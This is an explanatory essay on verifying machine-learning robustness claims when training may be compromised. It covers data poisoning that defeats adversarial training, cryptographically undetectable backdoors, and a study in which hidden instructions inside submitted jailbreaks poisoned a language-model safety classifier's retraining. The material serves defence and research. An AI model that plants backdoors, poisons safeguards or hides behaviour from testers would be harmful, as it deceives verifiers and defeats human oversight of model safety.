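# Verifying a model's robustness when its training may have been compromised

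## What a robustness claim says and how tampered training can make it false

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep behaving correctly when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. A robustness claim is a statement that a particular model has this ability for a stated set of input changes. The supplier, meaning whoever trained, adapted or distributes the model, makes the claim. Buyers, auditors, regulators and downstream developers rely on it, usually without seeing any of the training. Any of them who checks the claim is the verifier.

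The usual way to check robustness is to attack the finished model and count how often it fails. This works fairly well if the model was trained honestly, but much less well if an attacker tampered with the data, code, random numbers or files beforehand. The attacker may be the supplier or an outsider the supplier doesn't know about.

### Robust accuracy and certified radius

Most of the theory concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately so that the model gets it wrong. The change to a picture can be too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, traces early demonstrations to spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient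 way to generate such inputs by following the gradient (the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest).

"Slightly" is defined by the perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change that an attack may make or that a defence is designed for. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, which lets an attack shift each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws its models from leaderboards that use this budget for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and half of it, 4/255, for the larger ImageNet collection. A separate CIFAR-10 ranking limits the overall length of the change (the ℓ2 norm) instead of the largest single shift (the ℓ∞ norm), and a result under one limit does not carry over to the other.

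The formal definition is short. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, write the ordinary risk of a classifier f as its average loss on inputs x with correct labels y:

R_nat(f) = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

The adversarial risk puts a worst case inside the average:

R_adv(f) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The second quantity uses the most damaging change δ within the budget for each input, however rare or strange that change is. Adversarial training tries to make this quantity small. At each step, the training program searches for a damaging change, applies it, and trains the model on the altered input with its correct label. The search adds a lot of computation to training, and the resulting model usually loses some clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unattacked inputs.

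Nobody can compute that inner maximum exactly for a large network, so testers use the best attacks they have instead. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under those attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which is now the common standard. It combines four different attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as robust only if all four fail on it. Testers need different attacks because some classifiers resist one completely but fail against another.

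On RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy, while the top-ranked model has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. A third model had 71.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but this fell to 64.20% when testers added attacks prepared on the model it was built from. Robust accuracy measured by testing is therefore an upper bound, because a better attack can lower it but not raise it.

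Proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound. A certified radius is a distance around an input within which the prediction provably cannot change. One small network on the same leaderboard has a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% and a tested one of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy at that budget is known to within 0.4 percentage points. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

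### Attack success rate

For language models, the closest counterpart to an adversarial example is a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the restrictions on a model's outputs. Text has no natural equivalent of the pixel budget, so a robustness claim rests on a list of attacks and the share that worked, called the attack success rate. A lower rate means the model resisted more of the listed attacks.

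Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe the steps that produce an attack success rate. A tester begins with a set of base prompts, each a harmful request. An attack rewrites the prompts or changes the system's settings. A judge, which may be a person, a word-matching rule or another model, then decides whether each answer counts as a success. Finally, somebody chooses how to combine the results of repeated tries, and this choice alone can change the rate greatly. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01 and K = 392, values consistent with one published comparison, that probability is 0.98.

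The effect is just as large in practice. An earlier study reported a success rate of 0.31 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 160 prompts, with one answer per prompt and no attack. Chouldechova and colleagues also used no attack, but they sent each of the same prompts 50 times with a high randomness setting and counted a prompt as broken if a different judge rated any answer a success. They measured a success rate of 0.83.

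Judges add their own error. If the true success rate is α, and a judge recognises real successes at rate TPR and wrongly flags harmless answers at rate FPR, the measured success rate will average TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α). In an example from the same paper, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46 because the judge makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each system. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeatedly sending unchanged requests gave an apparent success rate of 100% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and 50% when a language model graded the answers.

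### The scope of a claim

Every robustness claim applies only to particular inputs, changes to those inputs, attacks, and versions of the model, whether or not the supplier specifies them. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) states nearly all of these in its abstract. The study names three Anthropic models, uses 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack, and counts an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models agree. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for fixed jailbreaks, jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, and prompt injection, where the hostile instruction is in material the model reads during a task.

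A model's measured robustness can vary widely with the environment, the safeguards and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported the prompt-injection results that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. On a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The claim that the model "resists prompt injection" would therefore be fair for the coding result but false for the others.

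A robustness claim also depends on which version was tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several configurations built on one set of weights (the learned numbers that determine a network's behaviour). An early variant, with the separate biological-safety classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

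### Where tampering can happen

Nothing described so far involves dishonesty in training. Many parties handle a model before a verifier sees it, and the table shows the stages from the first data to the delivered file.

| Stage | What happens | Who could tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The supplier gathers images, text or records, often from the open web | Anyone who controls a source page; data vendors |
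| Labelling or feedback | People or programs attach correct answers or rank a model's responses | Annotators; the operator of the labelling platform |
| Initial randomness | A random number generator sets the starting weights | Whoever runs the training or supplies the generator |
| Training code | Software adjusts the weights to fit the data | The supplier's engineers; maintainers of any library they use |
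| Third-party base model | The supplier starts from weights that someone else trained | The base model's developer and everyone upstream |
| Fine-tuning | Further training adapts the model to a narrower use | Whoever adapts it or provides the extra data |
| Conversion | A program compresses or reformats the weights | Whoever converts the file or maintains the tool |
| Distribution | A registry or online service delivers the model | The host; anyone who takes over the supplier's account |

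Tampering at the first two stages is called data poisoning. An attacker adds or alters training data so that the resulting model behaves as they want, and they can do this without access to the supplier. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change what they serve. Feedback datasets are smaller but more directly related to the behaviour that a robustness claim describes. Poisoned feedback can train a language model to respond to a word chosen by the attacker as a universal jailbreak.

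The software also gives attackers many ways in. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, found that a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems pulls in 11,508 packages, roughly 392 million lines of code. Early in 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency to publish a malicious release of LiteLLM, a widely used package. The release stole passwords and keys. In February 2024, researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public host for downloadable models, that ran hostile code on any machine that loaded them. Both were attacks on computers, not on what a model had learned, but someone who can publish a file under a trusted name can also publish altered weights.

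A model can inherit tampering from the base model it was built on. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which hidden behaviour planted in a pre-trained model survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training, so a downstream supplier can act honestly and still supply a compromised model. Changes introduced by converting a model are easier to overlook. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, produces a file that behaves somewhat differently but usually keeps the original's name. A robustness figure measured before quantization therefore describes a different model, even if nobody meant any harm.

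### Two ways for the claim to be false

Tampered training can falsify a robustness claim in two quite different ways, and a check that catches one may be useless against the other.

The first is a general loss of robustness. The model becomes easier to fool on inputs of every kind, and the reported figure is wrong. Tao and colleagues showed that slight changes to the training data can cause this even when the developer uses adversarial training. The supplier may sincerely believe the figure, for example if it followed a respected training method and quoted the robustness that the method normally gives, or if it tested with a weak attack. An independent tester with strong attacks and clean test data has a good chance of finding the damage, because it affects every kind of input.

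The second is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a pattern or phrase. The reported figure can be correct for every input tested but is false for inputs that contain the trigger. Testers who do not know the trigger have no reason to include such inputs.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, illustrate this with a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier to a fictional company, Snoogle. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank tests it on past cases held out from training and finds that it is as accurate as promised. But Snoogle has built in a backdoor that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few bits of the application, such as the least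 significant bits of the requested amount. Snoogle then sells a "profile-cleaning" service to people who want loans.

The bank's test fails because spot-checks drawn from ordinary applications measure average behaviour, and almost none of those applications contain the right pattern. If one in a billion contains it by chance, a set of a million random tests would miss it 99.9% of the time.

Robustness tests can miss a backdoor even though the altered input is very close to the original. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first, run in place of honest training, produces a classifier h and a secret key. The second takes any input x and the key and returns a nearby input x′ on which h gives the opposite answer. If h was right about x, then x′ is an adversarial example. A classifier can therefore have an adversarial example near every input, giving it the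 highest possible adversarial risk, while attacks without the key find none. Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some kinds of model no efficient test can distinguish such a classifier from an honestly trained one.

Some triggers exceed the budget. In the first published backdoor attack on image classifiers, in 2017, the trigger was a small patch added to the picture, and a patch can change the pixels it covers by far more than 8/255. A claim about changes of up to 8/255 could be true of such a model because it doesn't cover these larger changes. Anyone who knows about the patch could still use it to control the output of the buyer's classifier.

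### What a verifier may have to work with

How far a verifier can get depends on what the supplier hands over. Often that is the finished model and nothing else. With access to its answers alone, the verifier can run black-box tests, which only send queries. With the weights, white-box tests become possible as well, and these also inspect the numbers inside. (Security papers often use the two terms for the attacker's access. Here they describe the verifier's.)

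A supplier may also disclose the training data and its provenance, meaning the documented origin and history of each part. The verifier can then look for poisoned examples directly, but clean data does not rule out tampering. In one construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

The fullest evidence comes from the training run: the code, the random numbers, intermediate copies of the weights, and attestations. An attestation is a statement, signed by a person, program or chip, that a certain step was performed on certain inputs. This evidence is also the easiest to lose. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can regenerate a missing training record by training again, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights. A verifier who wants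 this evidence has to arrange for it before training begins.

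## How poisoned training data changes a model's robustness

Early work on data poisoning mostly concerned accuracy on ordinary inputs, and robust training proved a good defence. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from CIFAR-10 in which poison cut an ordinarily trained model's accuracy on one class from 92.71% to 0.36%. The same kind of poison lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points for models built with each of three robust training methods.

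A model can stay accurate and still become easier to fool. Tao and colleagues pointed out that the papers introducing several well-known poisoning methods included no measurements of the poisoned models' robustness. They defined a stability attack as one that targets robustness directly. The attacker makes small changes to the training inputs, leaves the labels correct, and tries to raise the adversarial risk of whatever model a developer trains on them.

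### How a stability attack defeats adversarial training

Tao and colleagues explain the attack with a simple statistical model. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numerical features. One strong feature follows a normal distribution centred on y with standard deviation σ. The other d features are weak. They have the same standard deviation but are centred on ηy, where η is much smaller than 1. One weak feature carries almost no information about the label, but a few hundred together carry a lot.

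The most accurate classifier for ordinary inputs uses everything:

f_nat(x) = sign( x₁ + η(x₂ + … + x_{d+1}) )

The robust classifier uses only the strong feature:

f_rob(x) = sign( x₁ )

Suppose η = 0.1, d = 300 and σ = 0.25, and an attacker can shift each feature of a test input by ε = 0.2. For the class y = +1, the attacker can move the average of every weak feature from 0.1 to −0.1, so that all 300 point to the wrong label on average. The strong feature's average only drops from 1 to 0.8. Both classifiers are right more than 99.99% of the time on unattacked inputs. Under attack, f_rob is still right 99.9% of the time, while f_nat is right less than 0.01% of the time.

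With clean training data, adversarial training finds f_rob. The training program applies the same shift to its examples, which makes the weak features point the wrong way, so the best response is to give them no weight. Reversing their sign would not help, because the shift would then reverse too.

Suppose the attacker poisons the training data by moving every feature by ε *towards* the correct label. The averages rise to 1.2 and 0.3. Adversarial training at budget ε can shift each feature by at most 0.2, which takes the averages back to 1 and 0.1, their values in the clean data. It therefore only cancels the poison, and learns what ordinary training would have learned from clean data, which is the fragile f_nat. Tao and colleagues prove this equivalence for linear classifiers.

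| Training data (class y = +1) | Strong feature, average | Each weak feature, average | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no training attack | 1 | η | f_nat |
| Clean, training attack of ε = 2η | 1 − 2η | −η | f_rob |
| Poisoned, training attack of ε | 1 | η | f_nat |
| Poisoned, training attack of ε + η | 1 − η | 0 | f_rob |

Somewhat surprisingly, the harm comes from making the training data easier. Tao and colleagues also analysed the opposite poison, which moves each feature away from the correct label, and proved that adversarial training still finds f_rob for moderate values of ε.

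The last row of the table shows the way out. A training budget of ε + η cancels both the poison and the original weak signal, while any smaller budget leaves some weight on every weak feature. The exact threshold depends on the data, but 2ε is enough for any data. Suppose the attacker has moved an example from x to x + p, where p is no larger than ε. Every point within ε of the original x then lies within 2ε of the poisoned version, so

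max over ‖δ‖ ≤ 2ε of L(f(x + p + δ), y) ≥ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y)

Adding this up over the training set shows that a low adversarial loss at 2ε on the poisoned data guarantees a low adversarial loss at ε on the original data, which the developer has never seen. The proof holds for any data and any attack that keeps its changes within ε and leaves the labels the same. But it does not guarantee that training will reach a low loss at 2ε, which is harder than reaching one at ε. It also bounds the loss only on the training examples, not on new inputs.

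### Results on image classifiers

Tao and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 by altering every training image by at most 8/255. They adversarially trained a standard 18-layer network (ResNet-18) and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack on clean test images.

| Training data | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Poisoned | 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
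| Poisoned | 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

Robust accuracy fell by more than 11 points while clean accuracy rose by almost 6. The statistical model predicts both changes, because weak features help on ordinary inputs but fail under attack. The rise in clean accuracy also makes the damage harder to notice, since a developer using it to choose between the first two models would pick the poisoned one.

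The poison also lowered robust accuracy and raised clean accuracy on three other image collections. Robust accuracy fell from 50.50% to 35.43% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), from 24.30% to 18.74% on CIFAR-100 and from 18.54% to 12.53% on Tiny-ImageNet. The poison also worked on five other network designs, so the attacker did not need to know which design the developer would use. By contrast, four older poisoning methods left robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 44.79% and 47.25%, close to the result of training on clean data.

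Training with a budget of 14/255 fully restored robustness, but the developer has to suspect poisoning first. The larger budget lowered clean accuracy by 8 points compared with the poisoned model trained at 8/255, and finding the right budget took several training runs. A verifier can at least ask what budget the supplier trained with. If it matches the budget in the robustness claim, the training had no margin against this attack.

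The attacker in these experiments controlled the whole training set. Tao and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of clean and poisoned images. They measured the robustness of these models with PGD-20, a single 20-step gradient attack that is weaker than AutoAttack, so the figures are not comparable with those in the previous table.

| Share of images left clean | Robust accuracy, clean images alone | Robust accuracy, clean and poisoned together |
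|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 37.61% |
| 10% | 30.65% | 41.51% |
| 20% | 37.99% | 43.66% |
| 40% | 44.95% | 46.98% |
| 60% | 47.17% | 49.20% |
| 80% | 49.78% | 50.56% |
| 100% | 50.63% | – |

When 80% of the images were clean, the damage had almost vanished. For every mixture of clean and poisoned images, the developer did better by keeping the poisoned images than by discarding them. So this attack suits someone who publishes or supplies an entire dataset. Tao and colleagues give the example of an organisation that releases its data for assessment but wants to stop competitors from building robust models with it. The attack is a poor choice for someone who can only slip a few images into a web crawl. Backdoors need far fewer poisoned samples.

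### When the test data comes from the same source

The figures above come from clean test images. A developer who receives a poisoned dataset and splits it at random into training and test sets has no clean images to test on.

In the statistical model, if the developer tests the fragile classifier f_nat on inputs that carry the same poison as the training data, an attack of 0.2 brings the averages back to 1 and 0.1, where f_nat is right more than 99.99% of the time. The developer would measure almost perfect robustness, even though f_nat's true robustness on clean inputs is below 0.01%.

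In *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and Gao (2024) found a less dramatic effect in the same direction in real networks. They poisoned both the training and the test images of CIFAR-10 with several attacks at 8/255 and adversarially trained at 4/255. They measured the robust generalization gap, which is the difference between a model's robust performance on its training data and on unseen data. A wide gap is a sign of overfitting. Under the effective attacks, the gap on poisoned data shrank while robust accuracy on the original, clean distribution fell. On CIFAR-100, stronger poison further reduced both the gap and robust accuracy. A developer working only with the poisoned data would therefore see less sign of overfitting, even though the model was less robust on clean data.

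One of the effective attacks was an older method that had barely affected the models of Tao and colleagues. It probably worked this time because the poison was twice as large as the training budget instead of equal to it.

A supplier's robustness figure means little if the test images came from the same collection as the training images and nobody has checked that collection. The verifier needs test inputs from a source the attacker could not have tampered with.

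### Smaller certified radii

Poisoning also affects proofs of robustness, but in a different way. Mehra and colleagues attacked models that use randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and computes a certified radius from how consistent the answers are. Their poison targeted a single class, kept the labels correct, and changed each CIFAR-10 pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8/255). The table shows the results for the "ship" class at the lower of two noise levels.

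| Robust training method | Average certified radius, clean data → poisoned data | Share of ships correctly classified with a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation (training on noisy images) | 0.521 → 0.059 | 85.76% → 26.84% |
| MACER (training to enlarge the radius directly) | 0.593 → 0.379 | 83.84% → 72.41% |
| SmoothAdv (adversarial training of the smoothed model) | 0.504 → 0.271 | 78.76% → 55.78% |

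The abstract gives the reduction as more than 30%. For ships and the handwritten digit 8, the reduction ranged from about 25% to 89% across all the training methods and noise levels. Poison designed against one training method also worked against the other two.

These smaller certificates are still valid. The procedure computes a radius from the trained model's outputs around a particular input, and the proof holds for any classifier, whatever data it was trained on. Mehra and colleagues attacked the smoothed models to check that they had actually become less robust. For ships at the same noise level, the average change needed to fool the model trained with Gaussian augmentation fell from 1.754 to 0.132, so the poison had moved the model's decision boundary much closer to the clean test images.

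A verifier will therefore see the damage by computing the certificates independently on clean inputs, but not by assuming the model has the radius that its training method normally achieves. Averaging the radius over all classes can also hide the damage. If one class out of ten loses 89% of its radius and the other nine keep theirs, the average falls by only about 9%, which could pass for ordinary variation between training runs. Reporting the radius for each class separately would reveal the loss.

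Mehra and colleagues also analysed a one-dimensional linear version of the attack, in which poisoning a fraction α of the target class with changes of size ε has the same effect as poisoning the whole class with changes of size αε. This is consistent with the way clean data diluted the stability attack, though the result for neural networks has only been observed, not proved.

### Adversarial training and backdoors

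Weng, Lee and Wu reported in 2020 that adversarial training made models memorise backdoor triggers more strongly in their experiments. One might have expected the training to block backdoors, because it teaches a model to ignore changes to its input, and a trigger is such a change.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that this finding was incomplete. In one experiment they put a 3 × 3 pixel checkerboard on 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all of which already belonged to the attacker's target class. They then trained at different budgets. Up to 12/255, the backdoor became more reliable as the budget grew, as Weng and colleagues had found. At 12/255 the trigger worked every time, and clean accuracy was about 80%. At 16/255 the trigger almost never worked, but clean accuracy had dropped to about 70%.

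The kind of change used in training mattered at least as much as its size. Gao and colleagues found that spatial adversarial training, which moves pixels slightly instead of altering their colour values, cut the checkerboard trigger's success rate to about 3%, with clean accuracy of 84%. It did not work well against a trigger that blends a faint cartoon over the whole picture, but ordinary adversarial training at only 4/255 reduced that trigger's success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%. Training against both kinds of change lowered the average success rate over seven triggers from 97.24% to 2.44%, while average clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%.

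The model of strong and weak features may explain this. A faint overlay consists of many small changes, so adversarial training suppresses it along with the other weak features. A patch changes nine pixels by more than a budget of 8/255 or 12/255 can undo. The training removes the weak features that would have competed with the patch, so the patch becomes one of the most reliable predictors of the label. Gao and colleagues suspect that spatial changes succeed because they distort the checkerboard.

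Manoj and Blum (2021) proved a more optimistic result in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They considered an attacker who stamps a trigger on examples of one class and labels them as another. Their learner knows every trigger the attacker might use and can find the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss over those triggers. With enough data, this learner will, with high probability, either obtain a classifier that resists the backdoor or discover that the training set is corrupt.

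The argument is that to ignore every allowed trigger, a classifier must give a stamped image its true label, but stamped images in the poisoned data have false labels. With enough of these examples, no classifier can both ignore the triggers and fit those labels, so the training loss stays high and the learner can tell that something is wrong. If the loss is low, the classifier ignores the triggers. In a short trial on handwritten digits, Manoj and Blum found that the robust training loss rose with the share of poisoned examples, and that models with a low training loss also had a low robust loss on test data.

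These results are compatible because the theorem assumes that adversarial training covers the attacker's trigger, and the training did not cover it in the experiments where backdoors became stronger. This assumption is hard to meet in practice because a developer rarely knows what the trigger might look like. Manoj and Blum also note that finding the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss may be computationally intractable, and they leave open how well the method detects backdoors in deep networks.

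Later work has mostly treated ordinary adversarial training as an inadequate defence against backdoors. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022; not the group that studied stability attacks) cite earlier studies in which making a model more robust did little to remove its backdoors. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) also conclude that adversarial training on poisoned data does not stop backdoors. They found a side effect that a tester could look for. When they attacked models with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, counting any wrong answer as a success, a clean model's wrong answers were spread almost evenly over the classes, but most of a backdoored model's wrong answers fell in the attacker's target class.

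A supplier's statement that it used adversarial training is therefore weak evidence against a backdoor. The statement is stronger evidence if the supplier says which changes the training covered, but it is evidence only against triggers that those changes would remove or distort.

### Language-model safeguards that learn from attacks

Suppliers of language models often place a separate classifier in front of the model to block jailbreaks. New jailbreaks keep appearing, so the classifier needs regular updates. In rapid response, the supplier collects jailbreaks that got through, uses another language model to write variations on them, and retrains the classifier on the results. According to Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, Anthropic uses this framework in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. Rapid response lets outsiders influence the training data, because a new jailbreak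 that someone sends to the system may supply examples for the next update.

Huang and colleagues rebuilt such a pipeline to test this. The classifier was Meta's Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, and versions of Google's Gemini wrote the variations. Each training set had about 6,000 examples, half of them generated jailbreaks and half harmless requests from real conversations. The attacker could not change the harmless examples or any labels, and could only submit jailbreaks that still worked. In these jailbreaks, the attacker hid instructions to the model that wrote the variations. Each submission led to about three training examples, so 18 poisoned submissions were enough to poison up to 1% of the training set.

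That was enough to cause two opposite kinds of failure.

| Error | Error rate after 1% poisoning | Error rate without poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking harmless multiple-choice questions | 100% | about 0% |
| Blocking harmless questions on professional law | 98% | near 0% |
| Passing harmful requests that contain the attacker's trigger | 87% | 6% |
| Passing jailbreaks made with a known method, rewritten to contain the trigger | 55% | 0% |

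The first two rows show that an attacker can target a loss of usefulness quite precisely. When the attack targeted one academic subject, the classifier wrongly blocked an average of 77.8% of questions on that subject, but only 4.7% on others. The last two rows describe a backdoor triggered by a set of references to Harry Potter. With a different trigger, the classifier passed 96% of harmful requests. It passed 98% when the trigger named a similar product that never appeared in the poisoned examples, so the classifier had learned a general association rather than an exact phrase.

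The usual validation did not reveal any of this. Huang and colleagues trained each classifier until it was at least 90% accurate on held-out examples of every jailbreak method, including the one the attacker had used to deliver the poison. The held-out examples came through the same pipeline as the training data and included poisoned ones, which is the same problem as with poisoned test images. The backdoor also appeared when the researchers put the poisoned examples straight into the training set and when they used a much smaller classifier, so it does not depend on one model or on the step that writes variations.

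A robustness figure for a safeguard of this kind applies only until the next update. Even if the supplier measured it honestly, an outsider may since have made it inaccurate by sending in a few jailbreaks. A verifier would need to know when the supplier last retrained the classifier, where the new examples came from, and whether anyone repeated the tests afterwards.

Huang and colleagues tried two defences. In the first, another language model screened each submission before it entered the pipeline. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones, and the miss rate reached 24.1% for the type of poison hardest to detect. The second defence replaced the model that wrote the variations with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to resist hidden instructions. The rate of wrongly blocked law questions fell from 98% to 0%. But the attack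 in that test used fixed, handwritten instructions, and Huang and colleagues expect that an attacker who adapted them to the defence would do considerably better. They ran all the experiments on their own reconstruction, so the results demonstrate that the design is vulnerable but don't measure how often an attack would succeed against a company's live system.

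## What tests of the finished model cannot rule out

Tests with clean data and strong attacks can usually measure a general loss of robustness, but no such test can detect certain backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this using methods from cryptography, where a secret is considered safe if no efficient program can find it. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

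### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares Train, the honest procedure that the customer asked for, with Backdoor, the attacker's procedure. Chance plays a part in both, so each can produce many different models. Suppose a test A examines a model and outputs 1 if it finds the model suspicious. With h from Train and h̃ from Backdoor, the test's advantage is

advantage(A) = | Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1] |

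A perfect test has an advantage of 1, and a test that flags backdoored and clean models equally often has an advantage of 0. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage, one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the scheme's size parameter n grows. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests that only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it also holds for tests that read every weight.

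Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and so is measuring robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so a model with an undetectable backdoor has to score about as well on both as an honestly trained one. A supplier who plants such a backdoor can therefore report every benchmark result truthfully.

The definition also depends on Train, so a model with a given hidden mechanism might be indistinguishable from the models that one training method produces but distinguishable from those that another produces.

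### A backdoor made from digital signatures

The most general construction adds a small checking circuit to a finished classifier. In a simplified version, the circuit overrides the classifier whenever the input matches a secret pattern of n bits spread across it. An ordinary input matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but anyone who knows the pattern can make an input match by changing at most n of its values. However, anyone who reads the network can find the pattern.

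Digital signatures remove this weakness. A signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key that can only check signatures. The attacker builds the public key into the model and keeps the private one. The model then treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature:

h̃(x) = the attacker's chosen answer, if x contains a valid signature; otherwise h(x)

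Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this backdoor is black-box undetectable for every training procedure if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The backdoor is undetectable because the backdoored and clean models give the same answer to every input without a valid signature, and no efficient tester can forge one.

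Reading the weights doesn't help a tester find a trigger either. Even with a full description of the backdoored model h̃, no efficient program can find an input on which h̃ differs from the original model h. Every adversarial example that a white-box attack finds in h̃ is therefore also an adversarial example in h, and the measured robust accuracy is the same. Someone who reads the weights might still recognise the circuit that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it, although they show that certain signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep.

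The construction is also non-replicable. An outsider who sees many triggered inputs still can't make a new one, because seeing valid signatures does not help anyone forge another.

### A backdoor hidden in the random numbers

Another construction by the same team withstands white-box tests, but for a much narrower class of models. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer. The hidden weights are random numbers that training never changes, and only the output weights w come from the data:

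h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

In honest training, each gᵢ is a vector of independent draws from a normal distribution. The attacker chooses a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, in which the product ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ almost always falls very close to a half-integer such as 0.5 or −2.5. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by an odd number of half-turns. This reverses the sign of every term in the sum, so the classifier's answer flips.

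The attacker changes nothing else in the training. The output weights can even come from a method designed to produce certifiably robust linear models. The key is also small. If an input has 10,000 values, for example, the attacker can use a key that changes only 100 of them.

The proof of undetectability assumes that no efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer, can solve certain problems about short vectors in high-dimensional lattices. Much post-quantum cryptography relies on the same assumption. The proof also makes the technical assumption that the classifier's score is not extremely close to zero on the inputs whose classification the attacker wants to flip. A variant for networks with one layer of random ReLU units (which pass positive values and block negative ones) gives the random weights extra variance along a secret direction. Its proof assumes that detecting such a direction,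 a problem called sparse PCA, is computationally hard.

Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. The trigger is always the same vector k, so anyone who obtains both the original and changed versions of an input can subtract to find k and add it to any other input.

### Why a certifier would have to refuse honest models

These results matter for robustness claims because a certifier is also a test. Suppose Train is a robust training method whose models have no adversarial examples within a budget ε. Suppose also that Train has an undetectable backdoor whose triggers fit within the same budget. The argument has four steps.

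1. The attacker's procedure produces a model h̃ in which every input has an adversarial example within ε.
2. A certifier is an efficient program that examines a model and either accepts or refuses it. If it is sound, it almost never accepts a model that isn't robust. Say it accepts h̃ at most 1% of the time.
3. The backdoor is undetectable, so the certifier's acceptance rates for h and h̃ can differ only by a negligible amount.
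4. The certifier therefore accepts the honest, robust model h at most about 1% of the time.

A sound certifier is therefore useless for models trained with this method, because it rejects nearly all the good ones. A certifier that accepts most of the good models also accepts most of the backdoored ones. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the argument also applies to robust training methods that nobody has invented yet.

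The argument holds only if the training method has an undetectable backdoor. For any method whose inputs have room for a signature, the signature construction provides a backdoor that certifiers cannot detect if they only send queries. So no efficient program can certify an arbitrary classifier's robustness through queries alone.

Conversely, if the honest models from some training method regularly pass a sound and efficient certifier that reads the weights, that method cannot have an undetectable backdoor within the certified radius. Some small networks do pass, such as the certified one on RobustBench, and their proofs rule out any trigger within that radius.

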